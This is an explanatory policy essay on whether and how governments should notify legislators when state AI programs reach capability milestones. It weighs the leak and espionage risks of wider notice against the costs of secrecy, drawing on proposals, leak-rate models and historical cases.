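# Telling Legislators When State AI Programs Reach Capability Milestones: Leaks, Espionage, Rival Responses and the Cost of Secrecy

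## What a capability notice tells, and to whom

A capability notice is a report to legislators that a state AI program has reached a capability milestone. A state AI program is an effort to develop or evaluate artificial intelligence that a government runs, commissions or directs, usually in secret. A capability milestone is a level of ability, set in advance, that evaluators find an AI system has reached. The idea comes from older American laws that require the president to tell members of Congress about covert operations and about sending troops into hostilities. As with those laws, the main dispute is over how many people should be told and how soon.

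Governments already buy, test and adapt AI for military and intelligence work, and some people want them to go much further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how such a project might be kept safe if the US government took direct control of it. She proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, each time the computing power behind a model grows by a set multiple, and whenever a model shows an ability from a list drawn up beforehand.

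Only that last trigger is a capability milestone. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, used computing power as its threshold instead. Companies above it had to share their safety test results but did not have to report that a particular ability had appeared. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the reporting threshold set well below the point at which the project would have to stop, so that its leaders find out while they still have choices. Her reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, and internal auditors and risk monitors. A law on capability notices would add legislators to that list.

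One example is a system that can do AI research unaided. Its operators give it a goal, such as a successor model that costs half as much to train. It designs experiments, writes and runs the code, and uses the results to choose what to try next, for weeks without a human researcher stepping in. Evaluators might define the milestone as solving a fixed share of research problems that would each take a skilled team a month. A legislature has reason to care about this milestone because a government with such a system could improve its other AI systems much faster and with fewer people, which also means fewer people in a position to object.

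### Five kinds of information

A full notice about that system from the program's managers might reveal that the program exists, what level it has reached, how it got there, what the government plans to do with it, and when. People who argue about "the secret" tend to treat these as one piece of information, although a rival would use each differently.

The program's existence is probably the least harmful of the five to reveal, at least where rivals already suspect it. A foreign intelligence service that has read the commission's public call for a Manhattan Project will already think there may be one. Confirmation still does some harm, because it cannot be taken back and a program's name or location helps a spy work out where to look.

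A rival that learns what capability level a state program has reached knows that the level is achievable and roughly how far behind it is. That isn't enough to build a comparable system. The harm depends on how the rival reacts, since it might speed up its own work, open talks or not believe the report. This makes the harm from releasing the level the hardest to estimate.

Disclosing the training method is different because it can do harm without provoking a reaction. A sentence or two on which technique worked could spare a competitor months of failed attempts, and the benefit lasts until the competitor would have found the technique anyway. Legislators seldom need to know the technique. They do need to know how the evaluators tested the system, since otherwise they have only the executive's word for the claimed capability level, but a description of the test can usually leave out how the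 system was trained. A notice can therefore omit the training method without weakening oversight much.

The same approach does not work for plans. If the government intends to use the system to break into a foreign network, a leak lets the target fix the vulnerability. But a plan to use it to sort through citizens' records is what a legislature exists to hear about, and officials could describe either plan as too sensitive to share.

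Finally, dates lose their value quickly. The day a system goes into use is valuable to an adversary the week before and nearly worthless a year later. But anyone who holds two notices, each giving a milestone and the month the program reached it, can work out how fast the program is moving, and that may be more valuable than either notice alone.

### The circles of recipients

The executive can send a notice to a handful of people or to everyone. In the United States the usual stopping points are these:

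| Circle | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gang of Eight (party leaders in each chamber, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee) | 8 members |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | A little over 40 members |
| House and Senate armed services committees | At least 83 members |
| Cleared staff | Several dozen on the intelligence committees, with more on other committees and in members' own offices |
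| Whole chamber | 100 senators; 435 voting seats in the House |
| Public | Everyone, rival governments included |

The armed services figure is a minimum, based on committee votes on this year's defense bill. *FY2027 NDAA* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records votes of 44 to 12 in the House committee and 18 to 9 in the Senate committee, so they have at least 56 and 27 members, respectively. The rows cannot be added to get a total because the groups overlap, with four of the Gang of Eight leading the intelligence committees. Notifying a committee rather than just the Gang of Eight expands the audience by more than the member counts suggest, because the notice also reaches cleared staff, the legislative employees authorized to see classified information, who do much of the reading.

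To read classified material, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person is fit to handle secrets up to a given level. Need-to-know is a judgment that the person requires the particular information for official work. An analyst with a top secret clearance who studies Russian submarines would not be entitled to see an AI program's test results.

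Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, without a background investigation, because an executive that could vet legislators could choose its own overseers. This constitutional exemption does not cover their staff, who must be investigated. The need-to-know requirement still applies to members, and it gives the executive much of its leverage, because the officials who hold a secret usually decide initially which members need it.

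### Two proposals

Nobody has yet proposed a pure milestone law of the kind described here to Congress, but two similar proposals show what one might contain.

The older proposal, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023), is by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who had served as a lawyer on the National Security Council staff. She takes the covert action statute as her model. Under that statute, the president must find that an operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He must share the finding with congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally before the operation starts, but in extraordinary circumstances he may limit the notice to the Gang of Eight. Deeks would have the president sign a similar "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk AI tool.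 It would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and record his determination that using it is necessary to promote national security and would not violate the Constitution or US law, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. He would then notify certain committees within a short period and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If that proved too onerous, Deeks would let Cabinet officers sign instead.

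Deeks's definition of "high-risk" covers tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, and also tools whose unauthorized disclosure would foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. The president would therefore have to tell legislators about the tools whose leak would hurt most, which a critic of broad notice will think backwards. Deeks argues that someone outside the executive should be able to offer a reality check on such tools, because an ill-conceived one could derail foreign policy or invite retaliation. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a March 2026 lecture in which she again recommended presidential sign-off, but conceded that members of Congress rely on the executive for their information, a weakness that any notice law would share.

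The second proposal is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced in the US Senate on June 2, 2026. Two relevant provisions would require the secretary of defense to notify the House and Senate armed services committees.

One concerns deployment. The secretary would have to notify the committees at least 15 days before the first operational use of any category of "high-consequence" AI, which includes support for lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the department's own networks, autonomous weapons and several other uses. In extraordinary circumstances he could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment, explaining the delay. The notice would describe the application and its mission, testing, safeguards and limitations, and would identify the accountable decision-makers and operators. In the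 terms used above, it would reveal a good deal about level, plans and timing and almost nothing about method, though the limitations and names would still interest a foreign intelligence service.

The other duty would give the secretary seven days to report a "covered incident". Most of these are thefts, intrusions and tampering. But S. 4656 also counts materially increased capability in such areas as cyber offense, chemical or biological weapons, and automated research toward more powerful AI, where the behavior "was not previously disclosed to the Department". A contractor would also have up to seven days to report such a finding, so two weeks could pass between its discovery and the report to the committees. The executive can move faster when it wants to. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an alert system for urgent intelligence that dates from 1959 and in its first year cut delivery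 time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

The bill would notify legislators of surprises and first uses but not of planned milestones, so it would serve overseers poorly in the case of the research system described earlier. Its definition of operational deployment excludes testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment, so a system that never left the laboratory would not trigger the 15-day notice, however capable it became. The incident rule would cover a contractor's model that turned out to be unexpectedly good at AI research. It would probably not cover an advance that the Defense Department had itself commissioned and monitored, because the department would have expected it. Neither rule would apply to a program outside the department.

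Gillibrand's bill had no cosponsors at first, and Defense One (2026) reported that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy law that Congress passes every year. The version that the Senate committee approved in June included some of those parts. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill*, from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), lists a ban on AI for nuclear launch, limits on AI in domestic surveillance, and notification of attempts to steal or compromise AI models that the department uses. It does not list the 15-day notice or the notice of increased capabilities, and no section heading in the committee's text, which Bill Sponsor (2026) reproduces as *Senate Bill 4784*, mentions either one. The committee therefore appears to have kept the provisions on theft but not the one on capability.

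A House subcommittee draft included a related program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an official chosen by the secretary would manage the reports. The full House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin debate on its own bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version, so the final wording remained open.

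Last year's defense act, already law, addresses the subject indirectly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe a committee of senior Pentagon officials that must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 on advanced AI and AGI, including where the technology is heading and how the department should govern it. The act requires only one such report, and reaching a milestone would not trigger another. The act also orders the department to assess its major AI systems, but it exempts systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those that exist solely for research or testing. A secret research system with forty users would be exempt on both grounds. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the exempt systems arguably represent the frontier of the department's own AI work.

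### The dispute

Critics of broad notice argue that a secret can't be taken back once it is shared. Each additional reader might talk to a reporter, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit or hack them. If word gets out that the United States has a system that does AI research unaided, a rival may spend heavily to catch up and cut corners on safety. The critics also say that telling eighty legislators instead of eight adds little benefit, since most of the eighty have neither the time nor the technical knowledge to use the information.

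Defenders answer that secrecy also creates dangers at home. A president with a powerful system that almost nobody knows about can use it against domestic rivals, or make a bad mistake that no one is in a position to notice. Eight legislators who may not consult their colleagues or their experts cannot write a law or defend a budget cut, and they have little means of checking what officials tell them. Defenders add that a determined foreign intelligence service may already have the secret, in which case narrow notice mainly keeps it from Congress.

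Much of this disagreement depends on factual questions: how quickly the risk of exposure grows with the number of people told, whether rivals speed up when they hear such news, and what executives have done when very few people were watching. The two sides are also closer on some of the five kinds of information than on others. A notice that described the plans but left out the method could satisfy both a critic who fears the method will be exposed and a defender who wants to hear the plans. No such compromise is possible over the level reached, because a capability notice has to state it.

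## How the risk of a leak grows with the number of people told

Committee notice would go to every member of the responsible committees and to their cleared staff. Critics say that each added reader makes a leak more likely. A leak is an unauthorized disclosure to the press or public by someone who received the information legitimately. Theft by a foreign state is a separate danger, since it can happen without any recipient disclosing anything. The critics are right that more readers mean more risk, but how much more depends on who the readers are.

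### A simple model

Suppose that each person who knows a secret leaks it at the same small yearly rate, p, and that nobody's choice affects anybody else's. The chance that one person stays quiet for t years is then exp(−pt), where exp is the exponential function. A secret known to n people survives only if all of them stay quiet, so their separate chances multiply to give exp(−npt). The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

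1 − exp(−npt)

When npt is small, the risk of a leak is close to npt, so doubling the number of people told roughly doubles it. At higher values the risk grows more slowly, because a secret can leak only once. If some people are more likely to leak than others, the sum of each group's headcount times its leak rate replaces np in the formula.

People who leave still know the secret, so the number to track is person-years of knowledge. If a notice goes to 200 people in Congress, and every two years 50 of them leave and brief their replacements, then after ten years everyone told will have accumulated 3,000 person-years between them, compared with 2,000 if nobody had left.

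### Where "four in a million" comes from

The best-known estimate of p comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could stay secret. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed and found, for each, the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure. He then solved for p by assuming that the probability of exposure within that time was at least 50%.

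The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, with 30,000 people and six years, gave 4.09 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave 4.20 from 6,700 people and 25 years. Unsound forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gave 245. Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. (His yearly rate for a whole group is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is almost the same as np when both are small.)

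Statisticians and philosophers have found many problems with this. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out on the journal's comment page, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that Grimes had used a formula that holds only for a constant number of conspirators in cases where the number changed. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point and used a corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021). The error does not affect the calculations for groups of constant size.

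The value of p is harder to defend. In the thread that nmrqip began, the economist Richard Tol judged three observations too few to support any conclusion, and the journal's handling editor answered that three estimates were better than none. The largest of the three is 60 times the smallest. The headcounts are also very rough. The figure of 30,000 was the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 people knew about it, p would be about 120 in a million.

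Another bias works in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, stresses that nobody can list the secrets that are still being kept, so a sample of exposed ones will make secrets look more fragile than they are. Grimes conceded that this was possible but thought his inflated headcounts more than made up for it. Nobody can check whether they did, because that would require data on the secrets that were never exposed.

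Grimes's estimate of p may also be too high for capability notices from a well-run program, because it is drawn from three scandals. The insiders who exposed them, Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, all objected to what their employers were doing. An engineer on a lawful AI program that has just reached a milestone has no such grievance, but would have one if the government turned the system on the president's opponents. So p depends partly on how the government behaves.

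### A worked example

With those warnings in mind, suppose a state AI program has 5,000 cleared workers and p is 4 in a million. Notifying the intelligence and armed services committees would add roughly 200 legislators and staff. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Who knows | Chance of a leak in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 program workers | 2.0% | 18% |
| The same, plus 200 people in Congress who are equally leak-prone | 2.1% | 19% |
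| The same, plus 8 people, each 100 times as leak-prone | 2.3% | 21% |
| The same, plus 200 people, each 25 times as leak-prone | 3.9% | 33% |
| The same, plus 200 people, each 100 times as leak-prone | 9.5% | 63% |

If legislators and their staff are no more likely to leak than engineers, telling them adds little risk. If they are 100 times as likely, telling them raises the yearly risk almost fivefold, and restricting the notice to eight people avoids nearly all of the increase. The 200 legislators and staff add more risk than the program's 5,000 workers once they are more than 25 times as leak-prone. Little is known about p, but this threshold doesn't depend on it, because it is just 5,000 divided by 200.

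It does depend on the size of the program. Need-to-know rules may mean that only 400 of the 5,000 workers ever learn what level the system has reached. The threshold then drops to two, and a critic's case is much easier to make about the milestone than about the program's existence. But if p is the FBI figure of 245 in a million, the chance of a leak each year from the 5,000 workers alone would be 71%, so not telling Congress would protect very little.

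The formula wrongly assumes that people act independently. Leaks come in bunches. A Senate committee survey reported by The Washington Times (2017) found 125 articles containing leaks between January 20 and May 25, 2017, about one a day, while investigators were looking into Russian interference in the election. If the same quarrel prompts five people to talk in one week, the secret is still lost only once, so for a given average number of leaks, bunching makes the chance of at least one lower than the formula gives. But a longer list of recipients also makes any one leaker harder to identify, which might make everyone on it bolder, including program officials. The formula omits this effect, which strengthens the critics' case.

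### Who leaks

No one has measured the ratio that matters, which is how likely a person in Congress is to leak compared with a person in the program. The closest evidence is a 1986 count by the Senate intelligence committee, which found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers over six months and attributed 9 percent of them, about 13, to Congress. The committee never published the study. Its figures are known from a *Washington Post* story cited in *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of why the US government tolerates leaks.

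The 9 percent figure is Congress's share of all leaks, but the model uses a rate per person. Suppose that 1,000 people in Congress and 10,000 in the executive branch handled such secrets in 1986, and that the other 91 percent of the leaks all came from the executive branch. Congress's share is then what we would expect if everyone were equally likely to leak. If the proper comparison is instead with a million clearance holders, the same 13 leaks make a person in Congress about 100 times as likely to leak as a person in the executive branch. The count of 13 is therefore compatible with both ends of the table above.

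According to Pozen, journalists and officials consistently report that leaking is far more common among senior people. Career staff seldom meet reporters and have much to lose by talking to them, while political appointees have policies to defend and reputations to build. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a former liaison between the military and the CIA, for a similar distinction between professional secret-keepers and loose-lipped political operatives. Most of the 5,000 workers in the example would be engineers, analysts and evaluators, who belong with the career staff, whereas legislators are much more like the appointees. The ratio is therefore probably well above one, and 100 is conceivable.

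But the executive has political operatives too, and they will know about the milestone before Congress does. Critics who compare talkative legislators with silent engineers leave these officials out. If the example includes 100 officials in the White House and the Pentagon who are also 100 times as leak-prone as an engineer, the yearly risk is 5.8% before Congress is told and 13% after the 200 are told. Telling them then roughly doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by five.

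Surveys show that senior officials leak, but not whether executive officials or legislators leak more. In the mid-1980s the Harvard lecturer Martin Linsky asked officials about their dealings with the press, and 42 percent admitted to having leaked at least once. Pozen explains that nearly all the respondents were executive officials at the level of assistant secretary or above and only a few were members of Congress, although Time magazine described them as White House officials and members of Congress. Time also reported that 78 percent gave countering false or misleading information as a reason for leaking. Half of those approached answered, and Linsky did not ask specifically about classified information.

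Even so, the 42 percent is a useful check on the size of p. If those officials had served five years on average, roughly one in ten of those who had not yet leaked anything did so each year. That rate is tens of thousands of times Grimes's figure. The two are compatible because a senior official knows hundreds of things worth leaking, while Grimes's p concerns a single secret. A critic of notice needs to know how often people leak one particular secret. Counts of leaks in newspapers do not give that rate, because nobody counts the secrets that never reached the papers.

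Members of Congress appear to be significantly more likely than their aides to give classified information to the media, according to a study by the law professor Kathleen Clark. She found that Congress had done so on a number of occasions, but far less often than the executive branch. Pozen considers the study the most careful on the subject, though it too relies on anecdotes.

The rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) may help to explain this. Staff must normally sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified material, and they can lose both their clearance and their job if they breach it. House members, unlike senators, swear an oath of secrecy once in each Congress. The House Ethics Committee can investigate a member over certain disclosures, but it can't take away a clearance because members don't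 hold one.

The number of personal aides with clearances is also limited. A House member may have at most two, and neither may see sensitive compartmented information, a restricted category that covers much intelligence reporting. A senator may have two, or three with a seat on Armed Services or one of several other committees, and party leaders can waive the limit. Committee chairs decide which committee jobs need a clearance. If the executive put a capability notice in the compartmented category, House members' personal aides could not read it, which is one reason to expect committee notice to reach a couple of hundred people rather than a thousand.

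Several well-known disclosures came from members senior enough to be in the Gang of Eight. In September 1988, House Speaker Jim Wright told reporters that CIA witnesses had described efforts to provoke Nicaragua's government into overreacting. The index of debates in govinfo's *Classified Information* shows that members argued about it on the floor for four weeks. A year and a half earlier, several versions of the Senate intelligence committee's Iran-contra report had leaked before the committee finished its work. Time reported that Dave Durenberger, the committee's ranking Republican and former chairman, had passed the findings to President Reagan. Patrick Leahy, until then the committee's vice chairman, later acknowledged letting a reporter look at an unclassified draft.

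Other members who disclosed secrets held no such post. Representative Robert Torricelli revealed in 1995 that the CIA had paid a Guatemalan colonel linked to the killing of an American innkeeper, and Senator Edwin Johnson talked on television in 1949 about hydrogen bomb research. These cases include only disclosers who can be named, so they probably over-represent members who spoke openly or carelessly. Still, they make it hard to assume that the eight leaders would be the eight most discreet people in Congress. The example assumed that the leaders leak at the same rate as everyone else on Capitol Hill. If their rate were ten times higher, the yearly risk with eight recipients would be 5.1%, more than double the program's own.

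### Why the counts are biased

Every count of leaks by source relies on guesswork, because reporters protect their sources and investigators seldom find them. Law enforcement officials told Engelberg (*Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*, 1986) that the FBI disliked leak inquiries, which rarely led to arrests and sometimes implicated high-ranking people. Some apparent leaks are good reporting from public material. Others are disclosures that a superior has half approved, which Pozen named "pleaks", a cross between plants and leaks.

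The people who count leaks also have a stake in the result. The 1986 figures came from a Senate committee that the CIA's director had been accusing of carelessness. The executive has the opposite interest, and it controls most of the investigations. Congress can hardly answer a charge of leaking when it cannot see the evidence. In September 2026 Representative Jason Crow, a Democrat, said that neither he nor his colleagues had received any information about a sweeping leak investigation by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation*.

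If the Senate committee had understated Congress's share of the disclosures by a factor of five, the true figure would be 45 percent, and the executive would still account for most of them. So even allowing for bias in the count, the claim that secrets mainly escape through Congress looks wrong, at least for 1986. The count is not evidence against the separate claim that a person in Congress is more likely to leak than a person in a laboratory.

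Scholars disagree about whether the executive could leak less if it tried, and the answer affects how much risk a notice to Congress would add. Pozen found roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaking to the media in 96 years. He argues that senior officials tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. An official who speaks anonymously can float a policy or answer a rival without committing the president. Sagar (2013), replying to Pozen, puts more weight on legal, technological and political obstacles that prevent the executive from stopping leaks. If Pozen is right, a president determined to hide an AI milestone could tighten discipline among his own people, and Congress would then account for most of the remaining risk. On Sagar's view, the executive would keep leaking anyway, so a notice would make less difference.

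### The executive's use of the argument

Officials have long cited leaks as a reason for telling Congress less, but the charge is hard to test. William Casey, who ran the CIA under Reagan, repeatedly blamed the Senate intelligence committee for exposing secrets. Durenberger, then its chairman and a Republican like Reagan, answered in April 1986 that the administration was the main source of leaks. The Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized* lists his examples, which included leaks about covert action against Libya and leaks by opponents of arms control to the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak. Evans and Novak, in *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*, accused lawmakers of leaking too many vital secrets. They presumably knew a lot about leaks, but they had no reason to blame their own sources.

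A briefing can lead to a leak even if no legislator talks. In 1988 the *Washington Post* reported that Reagan had authorized covert action against Panama's leader, Manuel Noriega, and a White House aide said the leak proved that Congress could not keep a secret. The chairman and the senior Republican of the Senate intelligence committee replied that reporters had called them with questions before the committee had heard about the plan. They suspected the administration of setting them up. The paper's editors told *Time* that word of a briefing on Capitol Hill had alerted them and that they had then got the story from sources in both branches. A special session on a state AI program could alert reporters in the same way, which is an argument for notifying legislators on a routine schedule.

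The Trump administration has acted on the argument more than once. In June 2025 the press obtained a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that contradicted the president's statement that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. According to The National Interest's *The Trump Administration Will Block Sharing Classified Intel with Lawmakers*, the leak came after the assessment went to Congress over CAPNET, a system for sharing classified intelligence, and the White House said it had to limit such sharing. Given the timing, someone in Congress could have leaked the assessment, but so could someone in the executive branch, which had it first. Democrats said the real problem was that the document embarrassed the president. Both explanations could be true, and a capability notice could raise the same suspicion if it undercut something the president had said about the program.

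In January 2026 the administration gave Congress no advance notice of the US operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and President Trump said afterwards that Congress tends to leak. There is almost no support for that worry in the simple model, where two hundred people, each 100 times as leak-prone as an engineer, have about one chance in 4,600 of leaking a given secret on a given day. But that result assumes the risk is spread evenly over the year, which is unrealistic because interest in a secret peaks just after people hear it, especially if it is about to become news.

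When John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, ended in-person election security briefings for Congress in August 2020, he said that members had gone to news outlets within minutes of one session (The Washington Times, 2020). Ratcliffe had an interest in making this accusation, but the speed he described is believable. A leak that fast can ruin an operation planned for the next morning. A capability milestone stays sensitive for longer, so a leak in the first week does about as much harm as one in the sixth month.

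The most recent example of a fast leak is from November 2026. On the 24th, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a classified briefing to staff of the two congressional intelligence committees and aides to the leaders of both chambers. The subject was Alice Huang, a former executive at a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. Her affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in the news for almost a month. By 7:16 the next morning, Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026) was quoting the *New York Times* on what the officials had said.

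It is not publicly known who talked to the newspapers. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes the details only to unnamed sources of the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, who could have been congressional aides, the briefers or other executive branch officials. The leaked details included the judgment that there was no evidence China's main spy agency had directed Huang to start the affair. Officials hoping to calm the story had as good a reason to pass that on as aides hoping to keep it going.

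Critics of broad notice can fairly point out that a classified briefing to a limited group of staff reached the press in less than a day. But this was close to the worst case for secrecy, because major newspapers were already investigating the scandal. The example also lacks a count of the classified briefings that month that produced no story. A milestone in an AI program unknown to the public might attract much less attention, at least until a reporter learned that the program existed.

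The agencies seem to have expected a leak. Deutscher reports that they left out their most sensitive information about Alice Huang, along with a classified memo on the relationship that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen. The staff asked for a copy of the memo.

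## Espionage against legislators and their staff

The officials who briefed Congress about Alice Huang could see the next morning that newspapers had printed their words. Espionage, the covert acquisition of information by a foreign state, gives no such warning, so a government may go on treating a stolen secret as safe for years. The rival state also gets the news first and can prepare while the public and most of the legislature still know nothing. A spy who has obtained one capability notice can often obtain the next.

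Nobody can work out a yearly rate for this kind of espionage, as Grimes tried to do for leaks, because the most successful thefts are never discovered. Investigators can sometimes tell how long hackers have been using their equipment. Chinese state hackers hide behind botnets, which are networks of hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren 2026) describes one that had been running for almost two years when the US government disrupted it in December 2023, and another that had lasted more than four years by September 2024. These figures don't measure how long the hackers had access to any one victim's files.

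Each extra person who reads the notice also gives a foreign service one more person to recruit. But a hacker who breaks into a committee's server can read whatever is on it, whether 8 people use it or 80. The risk of theft by computer therefore depends on how many systems hold the notice and how well the weakest of them is defended.

### Four routes

Hackers have repeatedly got into the unclassified systems that Congress uses. In November 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, confirmed a breach of its network. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025), the network holds private exchanges with lawmakers and their staff, including some on national security legislation. A US official told Lyngaas, in *Congressional Budget Office hacked, China suspected in breach*, that Chinese state-backed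 hackers were suspected. Reuters reported that the Senate's sergeant at arms had warned offices the intruders could use stolen messages to write convincing fake ones, so one breach might lead to others.

The next case came to light a month later. The *Financial Times* reported that China had hacked email used by staff of the House committees on China, foreign affairs, intelligence and armed services. Reuters summarized the story in *China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports* (2026) but could not verify it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusation unfounded. The intelligence and armed services committees would be on almost any list of recipients for a capability notice.

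Nobody should ever put a notice on these systems, but staff use them to arrange meetings and ask each other questions. An email asking whether a member is free on Thursday because "the AI program people need the secure room again" contains no classified text but would still be valuable to a foreign analyst.

A foreign service can also recruit someone who is entitled to read the papers. Jian Guo, a German citizen, worked in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024 for Maximilian Krah, a member from the far-right Alternative for Germany. On a visit to China in early 2024, Guo gave an intelligence officer a USB stick of parliamentary documents, some marked sensitive, according to DW's *Germany* (2025). A Dresden court convicted him of espionage on September 30, 2025 and sentenced him to four years and nine months in prison. Guo denied ever working for a Chinese service, and Krah testified that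 he had not known about his aide's covert activities.

The judge was convinced that Guo had been spying since about 2007, twelve years before Krah hired him. Much of what he collected concerned party leaders and Chinese dissidents, so political information alone can be reason enough to infiltrate a legislature. This should worry both critics and defenders of notifying legislators, because an aide recruited by a foreign service to gather political information would already be in place when the first capability notice arrived.

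In Britain's best-known recent case, police arrested Christopher Cash, who had been a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, in March 2023. In April 2024 prosecutors charged them with gathering information and providing it to China. The information allegedly concerned British politics, members of Parliament and government policy, according to Computer Weekly. Both men pleaded not guilty and have always maintained their innocence. The Crown Prosecution Service dropped the case in September 2025, saying its evidence did not meet the threshold for trial (New Statesman, 2025).

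The missing evidence concerned whether China had been a threat to national security at the time. A parliamentary committee thought it "not immediately obvious" that prosecutors lacked this evidence. *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds 'shambolic' processes in government* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the committee called the process at times "shambolic" but found no sign of a coordinated high-level effort to end the case. Since no court found that either man had spied, the case can't count as an example of espionage. It does suggest that prosecution is a weak deterrent, because the case collapsed 30 months after the arrests over how the government had described China.

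Recruiters also look for people who have left their jobs. In June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms. The FBI said Chinese intelligence had used the sites to approach current and former holders of US security clearances (The Washington Times, 2026). If 50 recipients leave every two years, as in the earlier example, there are 250 former recipients after ten years. They can no longer open the files, but they remember some of what they read and may need work.

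Careless handling is the third route. In 1952 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, began compiling a top-secret history of the hydrogen bomb. They hoped to show that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the program, had been negligent or worse. In January 1953 they sent six of the most sensitive pages to John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who led an H-bomb project and shared their view. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) uses FBI files to reconstruct what happened next.

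Wheeler took the pages on an overnight train to Washington on January 6, read them in his berth, and by breakfast could not find them. FBI agents traced passengers, questioned the porter and had the railroad car taken apart, but never found the pages. They thought someone had most likely thrown them out with the trash, but they could not rule out theft by a foreign agent. No copy has turned up in a foreign archive, and Soviet intelligence has never taken credit for stealing them, although its other atomic thefts were boasted about after the Cold War.

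Both sides of the dispute over notifying legislators can cite this case. Critics can say that congressional staff gathered into one document what need-to-know rules had kept apart, and then lost control of the crucial part. Defenders can reply that Wheeler, who lost it, came from the program and had a high-level clearance. They can add that few committee members knew about the history, since 16 of them appear not to have known it existed. The committee dismissed its staff director, William Borden. Wheeler got a reprimand, because the commission's chairman considered him too valuable to punish further.

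The fourth route requires no access to secrets at all. Committees publish calendars, agencies request money, and anyone can watch who walks into a closed hearing. Suppose a rival's analysts put the chance that a program reached a milestone this month at 20%. They know that the committee calls a special closed session after 80% of milestones and in only 10% of other months. When they see such a session on the calendar, their estimate should rise to

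(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

If the committee met the program's director every month, whether or not the program had reached a milestone, the analysts would have no reason to change their estimate from 20% after a meeting. A routine schedule therefore keeps foreign analysts, as well as reporters, from drawing conclusions from the timing of meetings.

Funding is harder to disguise, because a program that triples its computing budget must ask someone for the money. Officials can hide the request in a larger account, but then most legislators can't find it either. The CBO breach matters because questions about what an expansion would cost may reveal that someone is planning one.

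### The program as a target

A foreign intelligence service seeking a state AI program's secrets would probably start with the program itself. The program's engineers have access to the model and the training method, which are worth far more than a few pages on a test result.

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Another witness, H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. The White House had told agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had for quantum research,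 according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

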